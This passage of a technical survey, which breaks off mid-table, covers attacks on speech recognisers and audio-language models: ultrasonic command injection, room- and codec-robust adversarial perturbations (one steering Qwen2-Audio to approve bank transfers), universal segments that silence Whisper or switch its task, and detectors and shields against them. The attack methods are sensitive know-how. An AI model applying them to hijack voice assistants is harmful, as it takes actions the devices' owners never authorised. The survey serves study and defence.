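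Tests of the attack used 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to smartphones, against 130 kinds of background noise. The Echo responded to its wake word half the time at 7.3 metres. The greatest distances were 8.2 metres for Siri on an iPhone and 9.1 metres for a Samsung phone. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range. The attack worked from outside a house through open windows but failed when doors and windows were closed.

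More power might extend the range, but air is also slightly nonlinear, so sufficiently strong ultrasound produces audible sound on its way to the target, however well the loudspeakers are designed. Roy and colleagues did not determine whether ultrasound this strong would also cause audible distortion inside the ear.

Ultrasound can get past some barriers by travelling through a solid surface. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent it through a table top to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the speech, so they altered the command in advance to compensate. The median success rate for activating the assistant was above 89.8% on six smartphones.

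### Near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers

Laboratory sources produce frequencies that most household loudspeakers play weakly or not at all. Zhang and colleagues tested a Samsung phone's speaker on an Apple Watch only 2 cm away, and it worked at three of the five carrier frequencies they tried. At the two lowest, some of the sound leaked below 20 kHz and was audible as a cricket-like noise.

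They considered carriers just below 20 kHz unsuitable because children can hear them and the microphone's filter lets part of the original signal through along with the recovered speech. Later attackers did use this band. NUIT (Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan), published in 2023, used near-ultrasound that an ordinary loudspeaker can play, including the speaker of the device under attack. Ning and colleagues therefore say that a defence must cover 16 to 40 kHz. An attack in the lower part of that range is inaudible only to people whose hearing has declined at high frequencies.

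All these attacks deliver ordinary spoken commands, and none exploits a weakness in the neural network. The recogniser correctly transcribes the speech it receives from the microphone. When Roy and colleagues ran their recorded attacks through the open-source recogniser Sphinx, it recognised the words about as accurately as it did normal speech. Making the network more resistant to small perturbations would therefore not help against these attacks, and a more accurate recogniser might even transcribe distorted commands better.

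### A perturbation sent by ultrasound

An alert owner can cancel an ordinary ultrasonic command, because the assistant lights up or answers aloud when nobody has spoken to it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, therefore looked for an attack that works while the owner is already talking to the assistant. Their system, VRIFLE, combines the two meanings of "inaudible" in this field by computing a perturbation that exploits the neural network and using ultrasound to keep people from hearing it.

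They first showed that ordinary ultrasonic commands fail when someone else's speech is playing. They sent ten commands to four phones and had a commercial service transcribe the recordings. The character error rate, which is like WER but counts letters instead of words, was 10.8% for the commands alone. With speech playing at the same time, the error rate against the attacker's command rose to 96%, although the ultrasound was at least 20 dB stronger than the speech. The microphone had added the two voices together, and the recogniser could not separate them.

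A computed perturbation can be designed for this mixture, but it must also still work after the ultrasonic path has changed it considerably. Perturbations that worked as audio files all failed when Li and colleagues sent them by ultrasound without allowing for these changes. The usual method of predicting how a room alters a sound did not help, because it assumes a linear path. A small neural network trained to predict the recorded sound worked only at a fixed position, and moving the device by 3 cm was enough to make it fail.

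Li and colleagues instead measured two properties of the path to a given device from various positions. One was how strongly each frequency came through, and the other was the noise that the carrier alone caused in the microphone. They then searched for a perturbation that minimised the average loss:

average of ℓ(x + h ∗ δ + n, t) over x, h and n

Here x is what the user might say, t is the attacker's chosen text, h ∗ δ is the perturbation after the path has altered it, n is the carrier noise, and ℓ is the CTC loss. The attacker must average over many recordings x because they do not know what the user will say. A second perturbation followed the first and made the recogniser return nothing, to keep the rest of the user's sentence out of the transcript.

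Because people cannot hear the ultrasound, the attack does not need to limit its loudness or stay below a masking threshold. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps the attack by simulating the ultrasonic path and varying the perturbation's maximum amplitude, as a share of full scale. They tested it on 29,150 recordings that they had not used to compute the perturbation.

| Largest amplitude | Transcribed as "open the door" | Transcribed as nothing |
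|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 94% |

In another simulated test, with ten target commands and 7,200 recordings, the lowest success rate for any target was 92.8%. This is much higher than the 65% in the table, which suggests that the result depends on the choice of recordings.

In the physical tests, a loudspeaker played a user's commands while an ultrasonic source 4 metres away sent the perturbation. The attack succeeded in all 120 attempts when Li and colleagues modelled the path in full, in 26 when they approximated it with a simple low-pass filter, and in none when they ignored it or sent an ordinary spoken command. When they varied the distance, the attack succeeded every time up to 9 metres, in 88.7% of attempts at 10 metres, and less reliably beyond that. A portable source worked every time up to 1.5 metres.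 An ordinary high-end loudspeaker worked only up to about 20 cm, with a character error rate of 11%.

The perturbation is faint to people in the room but not to the speech recogniser. It succeeded in just over half of attempts when it was as loud as the user's speech, and in 95.5% when it was 5 dB louder. By contrast, the peak of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations was about 31 dB below the peak of the speech.

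The results also support the earlier finding that an attack does not need high frequencies. The ultrasonic path favours low frequencies, and the attack still succeeded 76% of the time after a filter removed everything above 4 kHz. The success rate rose to 92% when Li and colleagues accounted for the filter in computing the perturbation. Removing everything above 3 kHz lowered the success rate to 12% without this adjustment and 79% with it, but it also raised the character error rate on normal speech from 11% to 41%.

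VRIFLE has a narrower reach than these figures may suggest. It is a white-box attack on DeepSpeech 2, a recogniser from 2015. Li and colleagues used the phones as microphones and fed the recordings to DeepSpeech 2, so the results do not show that the phones' own assistants would have obeyed. Li and colleagues describe the same attack on an unknown model as an unsolved problem. Each perturbation is also computed for a particular device and may work less well on others. One computed for a Xiaomi phone succeeded in 94% and 83% of attempts on two other phones, but in only 32% on an iPhone 14 Pro. The ultrasound source also needs a clear line to the microphone, and its power has to stay low enough that the air does not make the signal audible.

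### Looking for the squared speech

The distortion v² that accompanies the recovered speech can reveal an ultrasonic attack, and Roy and colleagues built a detector called LipRead that uses it. Speech consists of a fundamental frequency, which gives the voice its pitch, and harmonics at multiples of that frequency. Each occupies a band about 20 Hz wide. Squaring the speech signal produces sound at the differences between the frequencies within each band. These differences lie between 0 and 20 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy.

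Energy below 50 Hz is not enough to identify an attack, because fans, air conditioning and wind also produce it, and an attacker can reduce it by lowering the power. LipRead therefore also checks whether the energy at the bottom of the range rises and falls with the voice's fundamental. An attacker can hide this pattern by adding low-frequency noise, but the noise raises the total energy, which makes the attack detectable.

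The detector's third clue is that the waveform's upward peaks are larger than its downward peaks, whereas in normal speech the two are more nearly equal. The difference arises because v² is never negative, so it pushes the signal upwards. If v ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, 2v + v² ranges from −0.75 to 1.25. Removing the constant part of v² reduces this imbalance but doesn't eliminate it.

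Roy and colleagues tested LipRead on 5 hours of human commands and 7 hours of attacks. When the attacker did not try to hide the traces, LipRead caught 99% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It also remained accurate when they added several kinds of noise to disguise the traces. They did not prove that a better disguise is impossible. The method works only for attacks that carry speech.

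Two later studies found weaknesses in LipRead. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *EarArray*, observed the lopsided waveform on a Samsung phone but not on an iPhone 4s or iPhone SE, so this clue depends on the hardware. They also cite work from 2019 suggesting that an attacker can conceal all three clues. VRIFLE avoids much of the detection because its perturbation is not speech and has no clear fundamental frequency for the low-frequency energy to follow. Li and colleagues' reconstruction of LipRead had an accuracy of 45% on VRIFLE recordings, which fell to 31% when they computed the perturbation to resemble normal speech in the three respects that LipRead checks.

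Zhang, Yan and colleagues had proposed a simpler detector with their original attack. They noticed that recovered speech differed from ordinary recordings between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and trained a classifier on ten samples. It classified all 14 test samples correctly, but a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true error rate of almost 20% at the 95% confidence level. The samples were also all recordings of "Hey Siri" in synthetic voices from the same two programs, so the test gives little idea of how the detector would handle other speech.

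### Comparing several microphones

*EarArray* relies on how sound travels around a device instead of the distortion inside its microphones. A 500 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 69 cm, so it bends around a smart speaker 10 cm wide and reaches all sides at a similar level. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, so the speaker casts a sharp acoustic shadow, and the microphones facing the source receive much more ultrasound than those on the far side. Squaring doubles this difference in decibels, so if one microphone receives 6 dB less ultrasound than another, the speech it recovers is 12 dB quieter.

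EarArray measures how unevenly a command's energy is spread across the microphones and passes the result to a classifier. In tests with commands from 25 volunteers and a synthetic voice, accuracy was about 99%. The level of the best microphone also showed roughly where the ultrasound came from, with at least 97.89% accuracy. Obstacles and nearby walls had little effect. A phone-shaped version with three microphones stayed above 96.8% accuracy.

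The researchers obtained these results on arrays they built themselves, because commercial devices did not let them record each microphone separately. The design also needs microphones facing different directions, but the smart speakers they surveyed had all their microphones on the flat top, where there is much less shadow.

An attacker can make the sound levels at the microphones more even by using two sources. EarArray caught 85.7% of attacks when the sources were on opposite sides of the device at equal distances. Roy and colleagues had earlier rejected a similar method because two opposed beams made the levels at the microphones look like those of normal speech. EarArray still makes the attacker's task harder, since such an attack requires two sources in the right places.

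EarArray does not depend on what the ultrasound carries, so it could in principle also detect VRIFLE. Li and colleagues think defences based on the behaviour of ultrasound may work against their attack. But a VRIFLE recording also contains the user's voice, which reaches all the microphones at similar levels and could hide some of the unevenness. EarArray's tests compared ultrasonic commands with audible ones but did not include mixtures of the two.

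### Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

Detection takes place after the microphone has converted the attack into speech, whereas a better microphone would not respond to ultrasound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues recommended such a microphone as the basic remedy and cited the iPhone 6 Plus as evidence that it was feasible. They also proposed a circuit that recognises modulated ultrasound before the filter and subtracts the speech it would produce. Roy and colleagues noted that an additional ultrasonic microphone could detect the attack directly in the air. All three require new hardware, so they do not protect existing devices.

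Ning and colleagues designed MetaGuardian, a cover that fits over the microphone of an existing device. It is an acoustic metamaterial, a solid with small internal cavities shaped to affect particular frequencies. Each cavity resonates at a frequency set by its size and absorbs sound close to that frequency, as a bottle resonates when someone blows across its neck. At 25 kHz, the depth of the cavity plus the radius of its neck is only 3.4 mm. A single cavity covers a range of 1 to 2 kHz, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 cavities. Ning and colleagues covered the whole range with three by placing them 0.1 mm apart, so that they influence each other, in a volume of less than 1 cubic centimetre.

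The cover needs no power and no access to the device's software, which manufacturers often keep closed. A second structure strengthens sound between 2 and 4 kHz to disrupt audible adversarial examples, and the opaque material blocks laser attacks. Ning and colleagues tested MetaGuardian on nine devices against three inaudible and five adversarial attacks, and it stopped every case they tested. They ran the tests under controlled conditions and within the distances at which earlier studies had found the attacks effective.

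A stronger source could overcome part of this protection. The design is meant to let through about a fifth of the ultrasound. If that refers to amplitude, the squared term reduces the recovered speech to a twenty-fifth of its amplitude, or by 28 dB. An attacker could offset this by transmitting at five times the amplitude, an increase of 14 dB. This would be difficult at long range, where power already limits the attack, but easier from nearby.

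In the second half of *SUAD*, Liu and colleagues present an active defence in which the phone's own speaker continuously plays an ultrasonic signal that disrupts incoming ultrasonic commands but leaves normal speech usable. They computed the signal in the same way as an adversarial perturbation, with the attack as its target. During training, they varied the timing and carrier frequency of the attacks because neither can be known in advance. They report that the signal blocked more than 98% of attacks across three types.

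Because of the squared term, a jamming signal can interfere with an attack without affecting the user's voice. The term multiplies two ultrasonic signals in the same microphone, and their product exists only while both are present. The recogniser keeps part of this product only if some frequency in one signal is less than 8 kHz from a frequency in the other. If the attack is much further away in frequency, the jamming signal would have to rely on its own squared term, which is always present and would also mix with the user's voice.

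Unlike a detector, jamming can stop a command before the assistant carries it out, and it doesn't require switching off the microphone. But the phone has to emit ultrasound whenever its assistant is listening. *EarArray* had objected to an earlier cancellation system for the same reason, citing reports of headaches, nausea and hearing loss from exposure to ultrasound, and its effect on pets. Because a phone's speaker is close to its microphone, Liu and colleagues can use low power, which should reduce the exposure, though dogs can hear well above 20 kHz.

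## Do the perturbations survive loudspeakers, rooms and compression?

Unlike ultrasonic attacks, most audible-band perturbations fail when a loudspeaker plays them, because attackers usually compute them for input as a file. Qin and colleagues measured the effect with simulated rooms. Their masked perturbations and Carlini and Wagner's had always worked as files, but never fooled Lingvo once the simulation added echoes. The echoes affected ordinary speech much less, raising Lingvo's word error rate from 4.5% to 15.4%. Later attacks survive playback or compression better, but their perturbations are louder.

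### What playback changes

A loudspeaker plays some frequencies more strongly than others, and a small one produces little bass. If part of a perturbation lies at frequencies the loudspeaker barely plays, little of that part reaches the microphone. The microphone also picks up some frequencies better than others, and the room and equipment add noise.

Echoes change the sound more thoroughly. The room impulse response h is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single sharp click: the click itself, followed by its echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. Any other sound x arrives as the convolution of x with h:

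x_h(n) = h(0) · x(n) + h(1) · x(n − 1) + h(2) · x(n − 2) + …

Each recorded sample is therefore a weighted sum of the current sample and earlier ones. Suppose one echo, with half the amplitude of the direct sound, travels 34 cm further and arrives 1 millisecond later. At 1,000 Hz that delay is one full cycle, so the echo raises the amplitude by half. At 1,500 Hz it is one and a half cycles, so the echo cancels half of the direct sound. If the loudspeaker plays both tones at the same level, their amplitudes at the microphone differ by a factor of three, or 9.5 dB. Moving the microphone changes the delay and shifts these peaks and dips to other frequencies.

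The room filters the speech and the perturbation alike, so it does not make the perturbation quieter relative to the speech. But filtering can still disrupt the perturbation, which depends on a precise pattern that gradient descent found for one exact sequence of samples. Speech is more robust because it has many redundant cues and recognisers are trained on recordings made in different places.

Playback also changes how the perturbation lines up with the recogniser's frames. With a file, the attacker knows which samples fall into which frame. A live recording can start at any moment, so the frame boundaries fall at different points in the perturbation each time.

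### Averaging over many distortions

The usual remedy is to minimise the average loss over many distortions, as VRIFLE did for the ultrasonic path. This method is called expectation over transformations:

minimise 𝔼ᵣ[ℓ(r(x + δ), t)] such that the peak of δ ≤ ε

Here r is a random distortion, such as the echoes of one room plus some noise, and 𝔼ᵣ is the average over all the distortions the attacker expects. As before, ℓ is the loss for the target text t, and ε is a cap on the perturbation. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) borrowed this averaging from work on images, in which researchers had 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle.

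Suppose a change to δ lowers the loss by 3 in one room and raises it by 1 in each of four others. An attack computed for the first room alone would include this change, but an attack computed for the average over all five rooms would not, because the change raises the average loss by 0.2. Fewer changes help in every room than in a single room, so robust perturbations usually have to be louder.

An attacker cannot average over every possible room, so the attacker's program draws a new random distortion every step or every few steps, and the errors of individual steps tend to cancel out. The program can still compute the gradient when there are echoes, because recorded sample n changes with original sample m at the constant rate h(n − m), where h is the room's impulse response.

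### Short commands hidden in music

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked the recogniser Kaldi with altered songs. They noted which fragments of speech sounds Kaldi detected in a spoken command, then changed a song until Kaldi detected enough of the same fragments in it. To help the attack survive playback, they included a generic model of loudspeaker and background noise when computing the changes. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases when Kaldi received the song as a file and in 96% when the song was played through the air. A song is long enough to repeat the command several times, and the attacker needs Kaldi to recognise it only once.

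Yakura and Sakuma's *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reports that none of more than 200 online listeners identified a command, though about 65% noticed abnormal noise. It puts the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the songs for playback below 2 dB, which means the perturbation had more than 63% of the music's power. Schönherr and colleagues add that the playback tests were limited and the attack had to be adjusted to particular loudspeakers and recording devices.

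Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech, using four-second music clips and target phrases of two or three words. They restricted the perturbation to 1–4 kHz, a band they chose by trial because it caused less distortion. They averaged the loss over 615 room impulse responses from existing databases, with random noise added. They played each clip ten times from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and ten times over FM radio.

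| Music | Hidden phrase | SNR at 100% success | Listeners who heard something abnormal | SNR at 50% success or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, solo cello | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% | 11.9 dB |
| Bach, solo cello | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% | 6.6 dB |
| Bach, solo cello | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City, pop song | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% | 12.2 dB |
| Owl City, pop song | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% | 14.6 dB |
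| Owl City, pop song | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% | 8.7 dB |

In the clips that always worked, the perturbation's power ranged from about a twentieth of the music's power to nearly equal to it. The pop song needed less added sound than the cello for every phrase, probably because the singing already contains some of the required speech sounds. Listeners compared the altered clips to a bad phone connection or heavily compressed audio. They did not rate the unaltered clips, so the perturbation may not have caused all of these complaints.

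Yakura and Sakuma obtained the 100% success rate by testing about 500 intermediate versions for each combination of music and phrase. They played each version ten times, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that never failed. Schönherr and colleagues object that this requires access to the room. The objection applies to choosing the best version, but not to the optimisation, which used only recorded responses from other rooms. The table doesn't include a success rate for a new room.

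Yakura and Sakuma also tested their method with parts removed. With the band limit and the noise but no room responses, "hello world" worked only when the perturbation was more powerful than the music, at about −4 dB. Adding the room responses reduced the power needed by a factor of 22 for the cello and 36 for the song. The attack failed when they left out either the band limit or the noise.

### Full sentences in unfamiliar rooms

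Qin and colleagues used full sentences rather than short phrases, but only in simulation. They computed perturbations for 100 recordings using 1,000 random room layouts and tested them in 100 others. They first lowered the cap on each perturbation's amplitude while requiring it to fool Lingvo in one random room. They then raised the cap by 300 units and required the perturbation to work in several random rooms at once. Lingvo returned the exact target 63% of the time, or 65% when they raised the cap by 400 units instead. In the same test rooms, it transcribed only 31% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations still did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

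Schönherr and colleagues tested Kaldi in real rooms. They described each simulated room by ten numbers: its three dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. They ran the main tests in a laboratory with adjustable echoes, placing the loudspeaker and microphone about 3 metres apart. They played each of 20 altered speech recordings up to five times.

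When the attack simulated only the first 512 samples of echo (32 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second), 5 of the 20 recordings produced the exact target at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, and none did at 0.65 seconds. When it simulated 8,192 samples (about half a second), 2 of the 20 produced the exact target at each reverberation time. The longer simulation made the attack less sensitive to echoes but the perturbation louder. The segmental SNR, which averages the SNR of short stretches of audio, fell from 7.6 dB to 3.2 dB.

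The paper reports that perturbations computed for rooms in general clearly outperformed those computed for rooms like the laboratory. For speech, the general perturbations had a word error rate of 42% against the attacker's target, compared with 65% for the tailored ones. But across speech, music and birdsong, each type produced the exact target with 6 of 60 recordings. The results suggest that an attacker gains little from knowing the room.

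In three other rooms, 4 of 60 attempts succeeded with a clear path to the microphone. Only 1 of 60 succeeded when furniture blocked the path or the loudspeaker stood outside an open door. Schönherr and colleagues argue that one robust recording is enough, because an attacker can compute many and keep the best. This works if the attacker can test them under realistic conditions, but a recording that succeeds in one room may fail in another.

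### Robust and inaudible at once

Masking limits where the attacker can add energy, while robustness usually requires more of it. Three studies compared the same attack with and without masking:

| Study and setting | Success without masking | Success with masking | Audibility, without → with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, simulated rooms | 63% | 50% | noise reported in 100% → 83% of answers |
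| Schönherr and colleagues, real room, short echoes simulated | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | segmental SNR 7.6 → 11.5 dB |
| Schönherr and colleagues, real room, long echoes simulated | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | segmental SNR 3.2 → 5.5 dB |
| Protopopov, real room, partial masking | 0 of 10 playings | 4 of 10 playings | still perceived as noise |

In Qin and colleagues' tests, masking lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, to 50%, and even that figure may be too high. For 19% of the robust recordings, the optimisation never found a masked version that worked in eight random rooms at once. If the 50% covers only the remaining 81%, the overall rate is about 40%. Listeners reported noise in 6% of the unaltered recordings, compared with 19% in the earlier test of masked files. Qin and colleagues think that hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise.

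In March 2026, Protopopov reported the opposite effect on success. He attacked Wav2Vec2, a recogniser that works on raw samples, using a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's built-in microphone. Each optimisation step summed the losses for more than 700 simulated rooms, filtered the sound to imitate the loudspeaker and microphone, and added random lengths of silence around the recording so that the perturbation would not depend on alignment. The weight λ of the masking penalty started at zero and rose by a fixed amount each time the attack succeeded in all the simulated rooms. He aimed for λ = 1, but the perturbation he tested had reached only 0.15.

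Without masking (λ = 0), none of ten playings produced the exact target, and the WER against the target was 44%. With masking (λ = 0.15), four of ten succeeded and the WER was 9%. Protopopov concludes that masking makes the attack more robust. A likelier explanation is that the masked version was optimised for 11.5 hours instead of one, and had to succeed in all the rooms again before every increase in λ. He did not run the unmasked attack for the same time. Each result also comes from ten playings of a single recording, and a difference of four successes to none can easily arise by chance.

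At λ = 0.15, the success rate fell from 40% to 20% when the simulation left out the loudspeaker and microphone filter, to 10% without the random silence, and to zero without the rooms. These samples are also small, but the WER without the rooms was 87%, so it is fairly clear that echoes are important.

Protopopov did not reach full masking because the number of steps needed grew exponentially with λ. He stopped after 10,000 steps, which took just over two days on his graphics card. So none of these attacks worked reliably in a real room with a perturbation that listeners could not hear. His result does not rule out such an attack, because a better optimiser might need fewer steps.

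### Getting through a codec

Many recordings reach a recogniser through a codec, a program that compresses sound for storage or transmission, without being played through a loudspeaker. Calls and voice messages often use Opus, and streaming services use AAC or MP3. Compression removes much of the effect of perturbations that attackers computed without accounting for it. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) found this for MP3 in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*.

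An attacker can include the codec among the distortions, but codecs save space by rounding numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. If a codec rounds to the nearest 10, inputs of 43 and 43.1 both become 40, so the slope there is zero. But raising the input by 10 also raises the output by 10, so the average slope is 1. Carlini and Wagner used this average slope in a method called a straight-through estimator. They ran the real MP3 codec to compute the loss, then calculated the gradient as if the codec had left the audio unchanged. Individual steps were probably wrong, but together they led to a perturbation that survived MP3 compression.

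Carlini and Wagner made perturbations that survived MP3 compression, but these needed about 15 dB more distortion. Using expectation over transformations, they also made a perturbation that survived random noise at −30 dB, with about 10 dB more distortion. Starting from their average of −31 dB, and for speech that peaks at 10,000 units, the perturbation's peak would rise from about 280 units to 890 for noise and 1,580 for MP3. They gave no success rates for either test.

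*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (May 2026) says that no earlier attack had been shown to survive a codec, which overlooks Carlini and Wagner's MP3 test. Its white-box, file-based attack covers more codecs and targets newer systems, audio-language models. It uses EnCodec, a neural network that converts audio into a compact table of numbers and back. The attacker changes these numbers instead of the audio samples, and EnCodec's decoder turns them into a waveform. During optimisation, the waveform passes through Opus at randomly chosen bitrates, with the same identity gradient that Carlini and Wagner used.

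The researchers tried to make Qwen2-Audio respond to 50 harmless banking requests with a chosen text, such as the approval of a bank transfer. For comparison, they ran an attack that changed the audio samples directly, trained it through the Opus codec in the same way, and used the same SNR of about 5.8 dB.

| Codec and bitrate (kilobits per second) | Success, changing EnCodec's table | Success, changing the samples |
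|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 24 | 44% | 18% |
| Opus, 64 | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 192 | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 32 | 8% | 10% |
| MP3, 64 | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 192 | 90% | 22% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 | 2% | 0% |

The paper attributes the difference to frequency. Opus and MP3 use most of their bits for low frequencies. Changes to EnCodec's table mostly affect frequencies below 4 kHz, and the optimisation moved the perturbation's energy lower still, with a third or more of it below 400 Hz. 88% of the energy was below 4 kHz, compared with 70% for the attack on the samples. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserved both perturbations about equally well.

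This explanation is only partly convincing. If compression had defeated the attack on the samples, its success rate should rise with the bitrate, but it stays between 22% and 26% from 64 to 192 kilobits per second. That attack may have been weaker even before compression. Training through the codec did help, however. In a test with music, the EnCodec attack without this training failed completely at Opus bitrates of 32 kilobits per second and below, while with it the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

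An attack that survives one codec may not survive another. AAC compression almost completely stopped the attack on Qwen2-Audio when the carrier was speech, but the attack succeeded 47.5% to 87.5% of the time when the carrier was music. Against Qwen2.5-Omni, it succeeded 54% to 66% of the time even with speech.

The perturbation was not inaudible. The attack on speech had three strengths, which set how far it could change EnCodec's table. The quality figures are averages over three models, and the success rates are for Qwen2-Audio:

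| Strength | SNR | PESQ quality score | Success without compression | Success after Opus at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 dB | 2.6 | 58% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 6.1 dB | 1.7 | 88% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3.7 dB | 1.3 | 92% | 92% |

At the middle strength, the perturbation had about a quarter of the speech's power. The paper acknowledges that this energy "is audible" and argues that it must be to survive compression, because a codec keeps what people can hear and discards the rest. This argument applies especially to masked perturbations, which attackers hide below the same thresholds that MP3 encoders use.

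Codecs keep some inaudible detail, especially at high bitrates, so an inaudible perturbation can sometimes survive compression. One of the researchers' results may be an example. They tested a version of the attack built on a different neural codec, DAC, on 19 music clips, and it had a PESQ score of 3.2. It succeeded on 7 clips without compression and on 7 after Opus compression at 128 kilobits per second. However, PESQ is designed for speech, and nobody tested whether listeners could hear the change.

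## Can one perturbation work on any speech or on an unknown model?

Most of the attacks described so far use the target recogniser's parameters to compute a new perturbation for each recording. This takes minutes or hours, so the attacker cannot do it for speech that has not yet been spoken. The attacker also cannot do it for a commercial service that keeps its model private. A universal perturbation works on many recordings, including ones the attacker has never heard, while a transferable perturbation works on a model whose parameters the attacker has never had. A perturbation can be universal without being transferable, and vice versa.

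### Training on many recordings

To compute a universal perturbation, an attacker minimises the total loss over a collection of training recordings x₁ to x_J:

minimise Σⱼ ℓ(xⱼ + δ, tⱼ) such that the peak of δ ≤ ε

The target text tⱼ can be the same for every recording or different for each. The attacker's program adds the current δ to a small batch of recordings, averages the gradients with respect to δ, takes one step and clips the result to the cap ε. It then repeats this on the next batch with the updated δ, so one signal accumulates updates from thousands of recordings. Changes that help with only a few recordings mostly cancel out, as changes that help in only a few rooms do when an attacker averages over many rooms.

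*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) showed that one perturbation could make a recogniser mistranscribe many different recordings. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a perturbation has to overlap the entire speech signal, which makes it hard to use on live speech.

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) compared a universal perturbation with perturbations computed separately for each recording. They attacked the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 by perturbing three seconds of each recording at an SNR of 20 dB. White noise at that level changed the WER by less than 0.2 percentage points. The universal perturbation raised it from 2% to an average of 13.3% over 12 combinations of timing, and the separate perturbations raised it to 13.5%. An attacker who knows the recording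 should do much better than one who does not, so the near tie suggests that the separate perturbations were far from the best possible and that the comparison is poor evidence of how much effectiveness a universal attack loses.

Xie and colleagues' own attack lies between the two. It takes the first seconds of an utterance, predicts the next words with a language model, and generates a perturbation for the three seconds that follow. The WER reached 35.6% only when the perturbation started with no delay, but the system needs about 0.6 seconds to produce one. With a one-second delay, the WER was between 11% and 19%, compared with 10% to 17% for the universal perturbation. The accuracy of the prediction may not matter much. When they replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's own transcript of what came next, the highest WER fell from 35.6% to 23.5%.

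### A short sound that silences Whisper

Raina and colleagues put their universal perturbation before the speech instead of on top of it. They trained a segment of 10,240 samples, or 0.64 seconds, to make Whisper output its end marker as the first token, which leaves the transcript empty. Each of eight versions of Whisper needed its own segment, which took between half an hour and eight and a half hours to compute on a data-centre graphics card.

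On read speech not used in training, the segments silenced Whisper for 97.8% to 99.7% of clips, depending on the version. A random segment had no effect. On recordings of talks, television programmes and volunteers reading aloud, the success rate was at least 92%. Most of the clips that Whisper still transcribed were long, and their transcripts left out much of the speech. For the medium-sized model, these transcripts shrank from 43 words to 25 on average.

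A model that outputs control tokens is vulnerable to this attack. The end marker is an entry in Whisper's vocabulary, so the decoder gives it a probability at every step. No speech sound corresponds to the marker, but its probability depends on the audio, so an attacker can raise it by gradient descent. The loss is −log P(end marker comes first). The attacker has to get only one token right, compared with ten for a ten-token target sentence. Decoding then stops, so later speech can't correct the error. An attacker who wants an empty transcript from a CTC recogniser has to perturb the whole recording.

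Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first token responded to small changes in different parts of the audio. In clips that the attack silenced, the medium-sized model was over 20 times as sensitive to the segment as to the speech. In clips that it failed to silence, the model was more sensitive to the speech. The segment therefore seems to work by outweighing the speech when the decoder predicts its first token. Its effect also depends partly on the task they trained it for. When they set the medium-sized model to translate instead of transcribe, the same segment silenced 51% of German clips but only 11% of French ones.

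Raina and colleagues call the segment imperceptible because it is short and quiet, but they did not test it on listeners. Its peak is 0.02 of full scale, or about 655 units in a 16-bit file. They expect it to sound like static because its energy is spread so evenly across frequencies. The speech that follows can mask at most the last 20 milliseconds, or 3% of the segment.

### Changing the task

The marker that tells Whisper whether to transcribe or translate goes into the decoder's text input, which an attacker cannot reach. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, trained a universal segment that made the medium-sized model translate foreign speech into English although its marker said to transcribe. They tried three strengths on French:

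| Length of segment | Largest amplitude allowed | Output in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.02 | 43% |
| 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62% |
| 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98% |

The 98% success rate is little evidence of how well a hidden attack would work. If amplitude is on the usual scale, where the loudest sample a file can hold is 1, a cap of 2 is no limit. The segment is also eight times as long as the others.

Under the attack, Whisper either produced English for the whole clip or continued to transcribe in French. A stronger segment only increased the number of clips that switched. This fits the way the decoder works, because an English opening makes an English continuation likely. Whisper had also learned both transcription and translation in training, so the segment only had to switch it from one to the other.

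Translations from French were close in quality to those from Whisper's normal translation mode. For Russian, the WER against a reference translation was 97%, compared with 62% in normal translation mode, partly because Whisper added words. Its output for 167 Russian clips began with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared only once without the attack. Whisper seems to have transcribed the segment itself as speech.

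### GhostPrefix

*GhostPrefix* extends the method to sentences the attacker chooses, to more types of recogniser and to playback through a loudspeaker. It calls its attack "synchronisation-free" because the attacker does not have to line up the sound with particular samples of the speech. During training, the researchers added up to two seconds of silence before and after the prefix so that it would work whenever the person started to speak. The attacker still needs rough timing. In the tests with live speakers, the prefix played as they began to talk or during a pause.

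The researchers attacked 13 open models: six versions of Whisper, three of wav2vec 2.0, and four from the Omnilingual ASR collection, two that use CTC and two that generate text one token at a time. They computed 29 prefixes, one for each combination of model and goal, using the parameters of the model under attack. The prefixes lasted between half a second and three seconds.

| Goal | Models | Result when fed in as a file |
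|---|---|---|
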